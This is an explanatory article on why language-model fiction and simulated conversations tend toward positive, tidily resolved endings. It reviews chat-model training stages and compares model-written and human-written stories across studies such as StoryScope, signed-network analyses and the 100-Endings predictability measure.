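# Why language models write cheerful, neatly resolved stories and conversations

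## What the tendency is and how a chat model is trained

Large language models are programs that produce text one small piece at a time. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models that their developers have trained to answer requests. People ask them for stories, and researchers and companies also ask them for conversations in which the model plays a patient, a customer or both sides of an argument. In these texts, characters who began in conflict tend to reach an understanding, and the last lines tend to offer acceptance or hope. Researchers have compared such text with human writing in several settings, and much of the debate is about how much of this tendency comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

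In an invented example, Marta comes home after four years abroad to find that her brother Piet has sold their late mother's house.

> "You sold it in March," Marta said. "You told me in June."
>
> "I rang you in February. You said you were busy."
>
> "You didn't say it was about the house."

A typical chat model's ending would run something like this:

> Piet looked down at his hands. "I was afraid you'd say no," he said. "I should have told you." Marta let out a long breath. "I should have come home sooner," she said. "It was never about the house, was it?" He took the old brass key from his pocket and laid it in her palm, and for the first time in years they laughed.

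Another writer might stop here:

> "What happened to her piano?" Marta said.
>
> "They wanted the place furnished."
>
> She waited for him to go on. Piet was looking for his car keys.

The ending with the brass key resembles a plot that Rettberg and Wigers (2025) often found in stories from one OpenAI model, as they report in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*. In that plot, someone lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition.

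### Four things in one ending

Complaints about model-written fiction usually lump together four things that are all present when Piet hands over the key.

His story ends warmly, with a gift and a laugh. *Positivity bias* means a tone more favourable or hopeful than that of comparable human text. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, uses the term in nearly this sense and raises the concern that making an argument more positive could change which side it takes.

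A *tidy resolution* settles the conflict and leaves few questions open, but it need not be happy. For example, Marta might tell Piet she will never speak to him again, take the next flight out and die abroad twenty years later without having written. That ending isn't cheerful, but it settles their quarrel and leaves the reader nothing to wonder about. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with human authors and found that Gemini's stories had the tidiest endings and also the bleakest settings, with 88% in the category "bleak and oppressive". Counting happy words would probably miss how tidy those endings are.

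Piet also gives way quickly, which shows his *agreeableness*, a speaker's readiness to accept, comply or be persuaded. Agreeableness describes a person in the text rather than the text as a whole, so an agreeable character can still come to an awful end. If Piet conceded every point and signed over his own flat, the story would be darker. When a model flatters a real user this way, researchers call it sycophancy.

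*Flattening* is a loss of variation in emotion, theme or style. A hundred stories in which somebody hands over a key would be evidence of it, but a single one would not. Flat writing can be neutral rather than cheerful, as in "Piet explained the sale. Marta listened. They went through the paperwork." In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had successive versions of one model continue human stories, and found that conflict and surprise gave way to neutral narration.

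Any of the four can reduce a story's *narrative tension*, the reader's sustained uncertainty about how things will turn out, but none of them has to. A detective novel can end tidily after three hundred tense pages. So a study that measures one of the four has not measured the others. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026), a survey that draws on literary theory, similarly recommends better measures of individual narrative attributes over a single benchmark for "narrative quality".

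### From text predictor to assistant

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which breaks into "un", "believe" and "able". Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one of these tokens, a step called *sampling*, then adds it to the text and runs the model again.

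Suppose a story has reached "Marta looked at her brother and", and the model gives "smiled" a probability of 60%, "sighed" 30% and "left" 10%. (A real model spreads its probability over many thousands of tokens.) The next word is drawn at random with these odds, so Marta leaves in about one run out of ten. *Temperature* is a setting that sharpens or evens out the odds. At a temperature of 0.5, "smiled" rises to 78% and "left" falls to 2%. At 1.2, the value that Li and colleagues used, "smiled" falls to 56% and "left" rises to 13%. The order of the options stays the same at any temperature, so if training has made a walkout very improbable, a modest increase will leave it improbable. Another common setting discards the least likely tokens; Li and colleagues cut off roughly the last 5% of the probability. Each word drawn also becomes part of the text that the model continues, so an early smile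 makes a later reconciliation more likely. A single continuation is therefore weak evidence about a model, and Li and colleagues took five for every opening.

The probabilities come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides into pre-training on huge amounts of varied data and post-training for a particular use. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers released the data and intermediate versions from every stage. The model first learns to predict the next token over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of text (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a request for a story, it may write more requests, as if continuing a web page full of writing exercises.

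Researchers often use the base model to show what a model is like before it is trained as an assistant, which is mostly fair. But Olmo 3's base model has already been trained on some instruction data, which its developers deliberately included in "midtraining", a further 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering.

Post-training begins with *supervised fine-tuning*. Developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to predict the answers. The task is still next-token prediction, but on different text.

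*Preference optimisation* needs a different kind of data, preference pairs. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) defines these as paired model outputs that human raters have marked for quality, helpfulness or safety, though in practice another model often marks them. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the model more likely to produce the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one.

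In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. For open-ended requests, the score usually comes from a *reward model*. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), this is typically a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. Developers train it on preference data until it can predict which answer a rater would pick. It can then score millions of answers that no person will read. The score covers everything about an answer. Reward models are known to favour longer responses, and if raters even slightly prefer quarrels that end well, the score can pass that preference on to the model being trained.

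In reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks whether the mathematics is right or the code runs, so the reward doesn't depend on human taste. No program can check a choice in a story, such as whether a character ought to forgive her brother. Olmo 3's last training stage uses RLVR, although its developers extended the method to general chat as well.

Post-training is much shorter than base training. For the reasoning version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine, including repeat runs. Post-training can still change a model's behavior a great deal. When tuning concentrates a model on a few of the many answers it could give, the result is called *mode collapse*.

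### The measuring tools

The simplest tool is a *sentiment word list*. Each word has a score, and software adds up or averages the scores for a text. VADER is a popular general-purpose list, and Syuzhet is one for literature. NRC-VAD scores words for *valence*, how positive or negative the emotion is, and separately for *arousal*, how intense it is. Anyone can check why a text got its score, but word lists can miss context. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of "never absolutely totally confident", which a word count scored as highly certain. In interviews with the investor Ray Dalio, counting words produced a correlation of 0.85 between gloom and certainty. When a language model classified the same interviews sentence by sentence, the correlation fell to 0.21.

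Fiction makes this worse because it often conveys feeling through objects and situations. "They wanted the place furnished" is the saddest line in the quarrel over the house, but a word list would count hardly any of its words as sad. Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings of sentences from Hemingway in *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*. VADER's correlation with the ratings was 0.43. Their method, which compares whole sentences with positive and negative examples, reached 0.62, about the same as the agreement among the human annotators.

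In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) partly avoided the problem by having GPT-4 name three adjectives for the main character's feelings at each sentence, then looking up those adjectives in NRC-VAD. This method doesn't require looking up the story's own words, but its results depend on GPT-4 interpreting the scene correctly.

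An *emotion classifier* is a model trained on sentences labelled with emotions, and it processes each sentence as a whole. It does much less well on text unlike its training material. *The BamNLP Emotion Hub* (Klinger, 2026) tested classifiers across 48 collections of labelled text. On a new collection of the same kind of text, a typical classifier performed 65% as well as one trained on that collection. On a different kind of text, it performed 53% as well. The figures were much higher, at 86% to 90%, for valence (how positive or negative a text is) and arousal (how calm or excited it is). A classifier is therefore more reliable when it labels a story positive than when it labels a sentence as expressing anger.

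Li and colleagues retrained a classifier for Reddit comments on literary sentences labelled by GPT-5.5, but it still found only about half of the sentences that expressed conflict or surprise. They argue that it misses such sentences equally often in human and model text, so the errors would shrink a real difference but could not create one. That is reasonable if humans and models express conflict in equally recognisable ways, but they may not. Russell and colleagues found that human authors name emotions outright 29% of the time and models only 8%, and a named emotion is presumably easier to detect.

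Many recent studies use a *language model as judge*, prompting a model to rate texts. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people and a model rate 100 human-written and 100 model-written stories with authorship hidden. People rated the two groups about equally for creativity, giving the human stories 3.16 out of 5 and the model-written ones 3.27. The model judge gave every model-written story a 5. This bias towards machine text is a problem, but another result matters more for the study of endings. On the human stories, the judge's ratings for surprise had almost no relation to people's ratings (a rank correlation of 0.01), which makes such a judge unsuitable for measuring narrative tension.

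Models seem to be more reliable when asked narrow questions about what happens in a story than when asked how good it is. Russell and colleagues had a model fill in a long questionnaire about each story, with items such as how often the narrative jumps in time. On a sample of 240 answers, the model's agreement with human readers was 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

"Too positive" means more positive than some human text, so all these scores have to be compared with those of *matched human text*. Tian and colleagues took film synopses from Wikipedia and gave GPT-4 the same genres and opening situations, with names and titles changed. Russell and colleagues worked backwards from published stories to prompts that could have produced them. Li and colleagues cut human stories off partway, had the model continue them, and compared its continuations with the authors' own.

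Whether a model's stories seem to lack conflict or surprise depends on which human stories they are compared with. Li and colleagues found conflict or surprise in about 41% of sentences in *New Yorker* fiction, about 26% in stories from writing workshops and about 23% in stories from a free self-publishing site. A model whose stories came out at 20% would be at about half the magazine's rate but close to the website's.

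### Text that stands in for people

*Synthetic data* is model-written text used in place of human text to train, test or study something. Developers want it because models need trillions of words for training and the supply of human writing is limited, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Conversations are scarcer still, and records of therapy sessions or customer complaints are often confidential. So researchers generate conversations with a *user simulator*, a model that plays the human side, or through *self-play conversation*, in which one model plays every speaker.

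A reader who dislikes a neatly resolved story can stop reading it. The tendency is a bigger problem for a company that tests a complaints assistant on ten thousand simulated customers. If those customers calm down after one apology, an assistant that only apologises will pass, and the company won't see how it handles customers who stay angry until it is talking to real ones.

Brothers and sisters do make up, so no single ending is wrong, but generated quarrels end in reconciliation too often. Suppose 40 in 100 real quarrels end that way and 95 in 100 generated ones do. A mediation service that trains on the generated set will be badly prepared for the 60 in 100 clients whose quarrels don't.

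The same goes for simulated societies, in which social scientists observe conversations among many model-driven characters. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) reports that simulated chats scored significantly more positive on VADER than human ones, and warns that characters in a group could amplify each other's optimism until the simulation no longer shows real social tensions. VADER's weakness with fiction is probably less serious in plain chat. A bigger worry is that the human chats came from PersonaChat and TopicalChat, two collections of polite conversations between paid strangers. If models are more positive than these strangers, the gap between simulated chats and a real family quarrel may well be larger.

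## How model-written stories end, compared with human ones

For *Journey of ChatGPT from Prompts to Stories in Games* (2023), Taveekitworachai, Gursesli and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a hundred short stories for a fantasy role-playing game. The prompt gave a setting and characters and asked for an ending, but didn't specify what kind. All hundred endings were positive. The researchers then asked for a hundred stories each with positive, negative and neutral endings. ChatGPT always produced the requested ending when asked for a positive or negative one, but 19 of the hundred stories meant to end neutrally counted as positive.

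The study's model, gpt-3.5-turbo, could write an unhappy ending on request, but none of the 100 stories it wrote without such a request ended unhappily. This is weaker evidence of a difference from human writers than it seems, because the study had no human stories for comparison. Most people asked for a 300-word story about mages and a kingdom would probably write a happy ending too. ChatGPT also classified the endings, so the 19 mismatches could come from how it wrote neutral endings or how it labelled them.

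In 2024, Tian and colleagues compared film synopses written by people with synopses written by GPT-4. Sixteen readers with a background in English or story analysis sorted 440 synopses by story arc, which charts the main character's fortunes, with three readers judging each synopsis. The most common arc in both groups was "Man in a Hole", in which someone starts well, gets into trouble and gets out again. It made up 31% of the human synopses and 51% of GPT-4's. Arcs that end with a fall made up 29% of the human synopses and 6% of GPT-4's. One of these, "Riches to Rags", in which the character's fortunes only decline, accounted for 15% of the human synopses and 1% of GPT-4's.

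Films are already fairly cheerful. By this count, 71% of the human plots ended on a rise, but GPT-4's plots did so even more often, at 94%.

The readers also marked five turning points in each synopsis. The early ones, such as the event that sets the plot going, fell in about the same place in GPT-4's synopses as in the human ones. GPT-4's major setback and climax came earlier, which leaves less room for things to go wrong and more for the aftermath. The gaps in valence and arousal also widened from the midpoint onwards, so GPT-4's synopses differed most from the human ones towards the end. Tian and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback might be responsible, but they did not test this. Li and colleagues later compared one model at successive stages of its training.

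### The same homecoming in 236 countries

Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4 a genre and an opening situation, while Rettberg and Wigers wanted to know what a model writes with almost no guidance. In January 2025 they sent OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential American story", replacing "American" with "Norwegian", "Angolan" and other nationalities, fifty times for each of 236 countries. They included the word "potential" because without it, the model often summarised existing novels in early tests.

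Most of the 11,800 stories in the study share the same homecoming plot. In the American version, a woman comes back from stressful years in the big city. A childhood friend or an elderly neighbour tells her that people are leaving, or that a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she stays. Of the fifty American stories, 23 have titles that begin "The Last Train". In the Norwegian version, the woman is called Freya or Astrid, and a forest spirit warns her that the village is out of balance with nature, but she still responds by organising the community. Twenty of the fifty Norwegian stories are called "The Whispering Pines". In one story for Ghana, the young people have forgotten the traditions because of their smartphones, and the remedy is a festival with traditional dances.

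Rettberg and Wigers compare the plot to Hallmark films, a line of cosy American television movies. In a *New York Times* count they cite, the heroine returns to the town where she grew up in 40% of 424 such films. But Hallmark films are romances, and gpt-4o-mini's stories contain hardly any romance. The stories also differ from the best-known Norwegian folk tales, in which the hero Askeladden leaves his family, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going home.

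The stories for Palestine and Israel apply the plot to a conflict that a festival can't settle. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force a village into a refugee camp. The villagers paint murals and hold vigils, the world takes notice, and a peace agreement lets them return. Words such as "gun" and "kill" don't occur in the Palestinian set. The Israeli stories keep the war more in the background, and their villains tend to be individuals or companies, such as a developer who wants to build a hotel on an olive grove. Jewish and Arab friends win over hostile neighbours with a festival or a shared artwork. None of these stories presents the wider conflict as over, and one Palestinian story has a hopeful ending even though soldiers are back in the village and the heroine expects the struggle to go on.

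Rettberg and Wigers ask how much of this the prompt caused, but leave the question open. Asking for "a Norwegian story" is close to asking for heritage, so fjords and grandmothers are a reasonable response. A prompt on another subject, such as a tax audit, might well have produced fewer festivals. The study also has no matched human stories. It is good evidence of flattening in one model under one prompt, but much weaker evidence about how models end stories in general.

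### Friends and enemies

A story can delay its reconciliation until the last page and still be full of characters who get along. Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, looked for this in over 1,200 science-fiction stories using *signed networks*. Each character is a point, and a line joins two characters who appear in the same short passage (here, about one hundredth of the story). A sentiment classifier scores every passage the two characters share, and the average score determines whether their line is marked plus one or minus one. If Marta and Piet appear together only in the quarrel over the house, their line gets a minus. A long enough reconciliation over the brass key would change it to a plus.

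About 47% of the relationships between characters in a typical human story were positive (an average sign of −0.06). For the models, the share ranged from roughly 62% for GPT-4o mini (0.24) to 83% for GPT-4o (0.66), with two Gemini 1.5 models in between. The human stories also varied more among themselves. In the human stories, characters who were each on bad terms with a third were often on bad terms with each other, so conflict spread through a group. In the model stories, the friendly relationships formed the tight groups, and the hostile ones were scattered.

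The sign is a crude measure of a relationship because it records the mood of the scene, so two friends in a burning spaceship get a minus. The human stories came from Project Gutenberg, where most books are old enough to be out of copyright, so some of the gap may come from comparing old science fiction with new. The models also had unusual instructions, which called for ten chapters and nineteen characters. Still, the difference is large. It concerns the whole story, but it also affects the ending, because a model that writes few hostile relationships has little to resolve.

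### Endings in 61,608 stories

StoryScope (Russell and colleagues, April 2026) is by far the largest comparison, and it addresses several of these problems. The stories average almost 5,000 words, the models come from five companies, and every prompt also has a human-written story.

The researchers took 10,272 stories from published anthologies in Books3, a collection of digitised books, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash derive a prompt from each one. It was told to name a character or setting, convey the story's theme and mood, supply a situation and a conflict, and leave the writer room for twists, in at most 120 words. Each prompt also included a target length. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote a story for every prompt, except for 24 refusals.

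The researchers used GPT-5.1 to develop questions about the stories instead of deciding in advance what to measure. The model first reduced 600 stories, six for each of 100 prompts, to outlines of features such as characters, events, setting and timeline, so that later steps would depend less on wording. It then compared the six outlines for each prompt, without labels showing which was human, and proposed multiple-choice questions that might distinguish the sources. Three rounds produced 408 questions, and merging near-duplicates left 304. Gemini 3 Flash then read all 61,608 stories and answered every question for each one.

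Thirty of the features separate human stories from those of all five models in a stable way, and Russell and colleagues call these the core features. The ones that bear most on endings are these, with the five models averaged:

| | Human stories | Model stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main conflict ends in inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Protagonist's own choices drive the resolution | 46% | 69% |
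| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Story takes a mixed moral view of the protagonist | 59% | 38% |

The brass key ending of Marta and Piet's story belongs in the top row. The house stays sold, nobody gets any money back, and the quarrel ends because Marta and Piet feel differently about it. If Marta had hired a lawyer and got the sale annulled, the resolution would have been external. The ending is also a resolution by choice, since Piet decides to apologise and Marta decides to let it go. If the buyer had died before the sale went through, the quarrel would have ended without a decision by either of them. If the narrator had added that a home is made of people and not of bricks, the story would also belong in the fourth row.

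Subplots are one of the places where a story can leave something unfinished. A story with a single line of events has one question, and it ends once that question is answered. The models' stories also had a more continuous chain of cause and effect and fewer jumps in time.

These are differences in frequency, as more than half of the model stories did not end in acceptance and over a quarter of the human ones did. Such an ending is also not a mistake in itself. *CraftAlign* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a revision tool built on StoryScope's questionnaire, points out that complete closure can suit a children's fable but feel formulaic in psychological suspense.

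None of the core features in the table records whether a story ends well or badly for its characters. A story in which a dying man comes to terms with his death, for example, still ends in inner acceptance. StoryScope shows that the 2026 models' stories tend to resolve conflicts internally, follow a single plot line, and state their meaning outright, but it doesn't show that the models share GPT-4's tendency toward rising arcs.

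Rewriting the sentences barely changes these patterns. A classifier that used only narrative features, not style, distinguished human stories from model stories with a score of 93 out of 100. When the researchers had Gemini edit 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple prose and redundant explanation, the score on those stories fell only from 95.5 to 93.9.

The model stories were also more alike. Russell and colleagues scored each story by how much its narrative features differed from those of the most similar stories. The human story was the most unusual of the six for 58% of prompts, compared with 17% expected by chance. Of the most unusual 1% of stories in the test set, humans wrote 42 and models wrote 41, though models wrote five times as many stories overall.

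*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) also reports that model stories resemble one another more than human stories do. However, it found human stories much closer to model stories than StoryScope did. In StoryScope, Russell and colleagues found that human stories form a group well apart from the models' stories. In the other study, a human story was more likely to resemble one from a large closed model than another human story, perhaps because those models write near the middle of the human range and leave out the extremes. StoryScope's method may explain part of the disagreement. It used GPT-5.1 to find questions on which the sources differ, and such questions will separate the sources more than a general comparison of plots would.

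### How the five models differ

The averages in the table hide some large differences in how the models end a story.

Gemini's stories, which had the tidiest endings and the bleakest settings, also have long denouements, the part after the climax that resolves what is left. Claude's stories escalate less than those of any other source, including human authors. They often close with an epilogue, and their last scene is more often quiet than a sudden collapse. GPT's stories are the most likely to leave a reconciliation partial or ambiguous. They overturn the reader's expectations more often than other models' stories (41% against 27% to 36%), they look back on events from years later, and gossip advances the plot in 64% of them.

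Suppose all three models had received the quarrel over the house. In a Gemini version, the town might be half under water and the mother might have died of something in the wells, and Piet and Marta would still have it out, forgive each other and spend two pages sorting her clothes. In a Claude version nobody would shout. The last scene would be set a year later, with Marta in her own kitchen repotting one of her mother's plants. In a GPT version she might hear about the sale from a neighbour before Piet rang, and tell the story twenty years on, when the two of them exchange cards at Christmas and have never discussed it. (These are inventions that exaggerate each profile. Plenty of real stories from each model would not fit.)

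A direct rating of closure may be missing from the core features because the models differ on it. A core feature had to distinguish human stories from those of all five models and vary little between the models. Closure is instead among the features that help identify Claude and Gemini. The claim that models write tidier endings than people therefore holds less consistently across models than the claim that their narrators explain the theme more.

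DeepSeek's and Kimi's stories are less distinctive. DeepSeek's reveal important background early, while the others hold it back. Kimi's are near the average of the model stories on almost everything, and the classifier had more trouble recognising them than those from any other source.

### A model filled in the questionnaire

All of these percentages depend on how Gemini 3 Flash judged the stories. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote one of the five sets of stories, so it was judging its own work when it rated Gemini's endings the tidiest. The researchers hid the sources' names and found that repeated runs gave mostly the same answers. The model's agreement with human readers was high, but the researchers checked it on only 12 stories. The two readers agreed with the model somewhat more than they agreed with each other.

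In November, Sedaghat Payam ran a larger check, reported in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026). He coded 400 of the model-written stories on 14 of StoryScope's questions and compared his answers with Gemini's for half of the stories. Their answers usually matched on straightforward questions, with agreement of 85.5% on first- or third-person narration, 79.5% on whether there is one clear climax, and 77% on the overall shape of the arc. Agreement was 34.5% on the degree of closure and 28.5% on how far the protagonist takes the initiative.

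That is a poor result for the items that matter most for endings. It is less serious than it looks, because these items are graded and a difference of one step counts as a miss. Often he had coded a protagonist as mostly taking the initiative where Gemini had chosen a mix of initiative and reaction. He was also the only annotator, he worked from labels drafted by an AI system, and he doesn't claim that his answers are better. But a rating that a careful reader reproduces in only one story out of three can't support fine distinctions about which model resolves its plots more fully. The figures in the table come from other questions, which he didn't check.

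His audit contains only model-written stories, so it does not show whether Gemini misreads human and model fiction differently. Such a difference could make the measured gaps too wide or too narrow.

The prompts also complicate the comparison, because they may account for some of the inner acceptance in the model stories and some of the commentary on theme. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each prompt from the finished human story, under instructions to convey the theme. One published example asks for a story about a bone specialist who joins a police investigation, and it specifies that the experience ends up "forever altering her perspective on the living and the dead". This prompt calls for an ending with an inner change and more or less states what the story means, while the human author had no such instructions.

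Sedaghat Payam's main result suggests that prompts shape the stories a good deal. Across 213 features, stories by two different models were about 41% closer when written from the same prompt than when written from similar ones. That figure depends on who codes the features. On a sample of 40 prompts and 14 features, it was 38% when Gemini did the coding and 19% when he did it himself. Nobody has yet measured how much of the gap between human and model endings would remain if the prompts did not mention the theme.

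Story length doesn't explain the overall difference, because the classifier did equally well when the researchers compared stories of matching length. Length could still account for part of the gap in subplots. GPT and Claude wrote stories about as long as the human ones, but Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi averaged around 3,000 words against the human authors' 6,400, which leaves less room for a subplot. The researchers also checked for copying, since the anthologies include famous stories by Poe and Conan Doyle that the models may have memorised. Fewer than 1% of the model stories showed suspicious overlap, and leaving out the prompts for those stories changed almost nothing.

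### Published authors and Reddit writers

An anthology story has already been selected by at least one editor, often two. If editors like ambiguity, StoryScope's results for human stories reflect editors' taste as much as writers' habits. A comparison with unselected stories by amateurs would help separate the two.

*CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared protagonists in human-written and model-written stories. The researchers took 200 recent stories from a Reddit forum for short fiction, derived prompts from them, and collected 4,400 stories from eight models. They classified each protagonist on eight either-or traits from literary theory, such as complex or simple, and changing or static. On seven of the eight traits, the majority of human-written protagonists and the majority of model-written ones fell on the same side. They differed on closure, because most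 human-written protagonists ended with something about them unresolved, while most model-written ones had a finished story. The models' characters were also more likely to change during the story, which fits the endings in inner acceptance that StoryScope found.

Amateurs on Reddit also write open endings, so these aren't only an editor's preference. Larger models closed their characters' stories about as often as smaller ones, so a bigger model alone doesn't make open endings more common. Genre made some difference, and in science fiction and fantasy only 59% of the models' protagonists had a finished story. Only 3% of the prompts got the same closure label on every run, which suggests that a model can often write an open ending but is less likely to write one than a closed one.

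A model classified the stories here too, and the expert readers who prepared the test set agreed with one another only moderately on the eight traits. The models that wrote the stories, which include GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama, Phi-3 and Mistral, are older and mostly smaller than StoryScope's. The study adds a different human baseline and a different set of models, and its result for closure is in the same direction.

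There is less evidence on newer models. The detailed figures on endings describe models from 2025 and early 2026, because Sedaghat Payam generated no new stories and Yang and colleagues trained and tested their tool on StoryScope's collection. GPT's ambiguous reconciliations or Claude's epilogues may disappear in the next version. Repeating the measurement would be fairly cheap, since Russell and colleagues have released their prompts and code, and producing and labelling their whole collection cost about $4,400.

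## Endings that can be guessed early, and what judges and readers prefer

StoryScope's questionnaire records how a story ended, after a model has read all of it. Human readers, though, guess at the ending while they are still reading. In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often such guesses are right, using a method they call 100-Endings.

The language model Qwen3-32B receives a story up to a certain sentence and guesses the ending in a few lines. It does this a hundred times independently, at a temperature of 1.2 so that the guesses vary. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, compares each guess with the rest of the real story and outputs yes if the guess is broadly right and no if it isn't. The share of noes is the *no-rate* at that sentence. The software repeats this after each sentence from 10% to 99% of the way through the text, skipping very short sentences. The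 story's score is the average no-rate, and a high score means that the ending was hard to guess.

Suppose a short version of the quarrel over the house gets only five checks, with 100 guesses at each. In the first three, 90, 80 and 85 guesses miss. Then Piet admits that he was afraid Marta would say no, and the misses drop to 30 and, on the last page, to 15. The story's score is the average of the five no-rates, 0.60. Sui and colleagues also report the average for the last fifth of the text, here 0.15, and a measure of how long tension lasts. For each peak in the no-rate, they find the lowest value in the next ten checks and calculate how much of the peak is left. The quarrel has one peak, at 0.85, which falls to 0.15, so 18% of it is left.

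They applied the method to *New Yorker* stories from 1945 to 2019, to two collections of amateur fiction, and to stories by the ten models then at the top of EQ-Bench, a creative-writing leaderboard. No story had more than 5,000 words.

| | Stories | No-rate, whole story | No-rate, last fifth | Peaks retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *New Yorker* | 261 | 0.765 | 0.607 | 52% |
| Tell Me a Story (amateur, curated) | 100 | 0.693 | 0.311 | 39% |
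| StoryStar (amateur, uncurated) | 100 | 0.656 | 0.375 | 35% |
| Ten leading models | 320 | 0.630 | 0.215 | 23% |

Over the whole story, the models are not far below the amateurs. The big difference is in the last fifth, where about 61% of guesses about a *New Yorker* ending are still wrong, compared with about 22% for a model's ending.

One prompt given to the models calls for a story with a quiet, ambiguous ending about a famous actor who hides from photographers in a small Welsh bookshop. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's version, the owner is curt with him for almost two thirds of the story. Then she offers him tea in the back room and tells him he has given an honest answer. From there the romance is easy to guess, and the no-rate drops to 0.29. Sui and colleagues compare this with John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", in which a husband walks a female guest home while his wife stays in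 with a cold. The guest shows him her tiny apartment, and nothing happens. With 91% of the text revealed, 45 of the 100 guesses were still wrong, including one that he would pull her to him.

### What the model judge rewarded

EQ-Bench ranks the same groups differently. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 4, marks each story on 22 criteria, such as prose quality and how well the story follows its instructions, to give a score out of 100. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 82 and 84, while the *New Yorker* stories scored 78.6. The judge could tell good writing from bad to some extent, since it gave the two amateur collections 60.9 and 45.8. Sui and colleagues consider it implausible that a model's first draft beats fiction that professionals revised for months and editors selected. They conclude that the rubric omits an important quality, tension.

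That explanation is incomplete. None of the criteria measures tension directly, but eight come close. One penalises unsurprising stories. Another, "Incongruent Ending Positivity", penalises an ending that is too positive for the story before it, which fairly describes the brass key ending. On these eight criteria, GPT-5.2 scored 83.9 and the *New Yorker* stories scored 78.4. The lead is uncertain because it rests on 53 *New Yorker* stories, with a margin of error of about four points. Still, a model judge evidently doesn't mark down predictable or overly cheerful endings just because the rubric includes criteria about them.

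One reason may be that the judge grades the story after reading to the end, when nothing is uncertain any more. A resolved plot then looks well built, and a story that stops while Piet is looking for his car keys may look unfinished. Sui and colleagues add that model judges tend to treat urgent language and named emotions as signs of drama, without checking whether the story has withheld any information.

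Model judges may also prefer text that resembles their own. Tutone and colleagues hid authorship from the judge that gave every model-written story top marks, so it must have been responding to the text itself. If tidy endings are part of that resemblance, this preference would favor them. But the judge might equally have been rewarding smooth sentences, and neither study changed only the ending to test its effect on the score.

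Some indirect evidence suggests that models give more weight to style than to plot. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked six models to choose twenty requirements for a story from a list of 200, with fifty each on events, characters, setting and style. The models chose style requirements 78% more often than event requirements, and telling them to aim for quality, including a cohesive plot, made almost no difference. Choosing requirements is different from grading a story, but a judge with these priorities would probably not mark a polished story down much for a predictable plot.

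### Length and genre

The *New Yorker* stories average 3,365 words and the models' stories 1,367, and a longer story might be harder to predict because more can happen in it. Sui and colleagues tested this with a regression. An increase of one standard deviation in length added only about 0.02 to a story's no-rate, and the models' stories were still 0.10 to 0.12 below the *New Yorker* stories after controlling for length.

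But that regression covers the whole-story average, and the most striking gap is in the last fifth, where length matters more. *New Yorker* stories of more than 3,125 words had a late no-rate of 0.69, compared with only 0.33 for those between 1,070 and 1,789 words. Model stories in this shorter range, which is typical for models, averaged 0.22. The gap there is about 0.10, a quarter of the overall difference (0.607 versus 0.215), though only 26 *New Yorker* stories are that short. Between 1,789 and 3,125 words, where both groups have more than fifty stories, the rates are 0.55 for the *New Yorker* and 0.30 for models. The *New Yorker* has a higher rate at every length, but its longer stories account for much of the overall difference.

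Genre seems to matter less, explaining under 3% of the variation among the *New Yorker* stories. For love stories, Sui and colleagues found an average no-rate of 0.75 across the magazine's 24 and 0.56 across the models' 40. The averages for ghost and horror stories were almost the same, at 0.68 for the magazine and 0.67 for the models, but only five of those stories came from the magazine.

### Whose guesses are they?

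A more serious objection is that the guesses come from a chat model, which may have the habit under study. If Qwen tends to predict reconciliations, it will guess those endings correctly and miss Updike's, whatever a human reader would have expected. The no-rate would then partly measure how far an ending is from what a language model would write.

One of the paper's own checks makes this more plausible. Sui and colleagues had two other models rate how varied each set of a hundred guesses was. The sets for *New Yorker* stories and for model stories turned out equally varied, at about 3.0 out of 5 according to one rater and 3.9 according to the other. Sui and colleagues infer that the model stories constrain their endings more tightly. But a story that gives more away should make the guesses bunch together, and these did not. They were spread just as widely and happened to land closer to the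 real ending, which is what one would expect if Qwen and the story's author had the same defaults. (A five-point rating may be too coarse to detect bunching, so this isn't decisive.)

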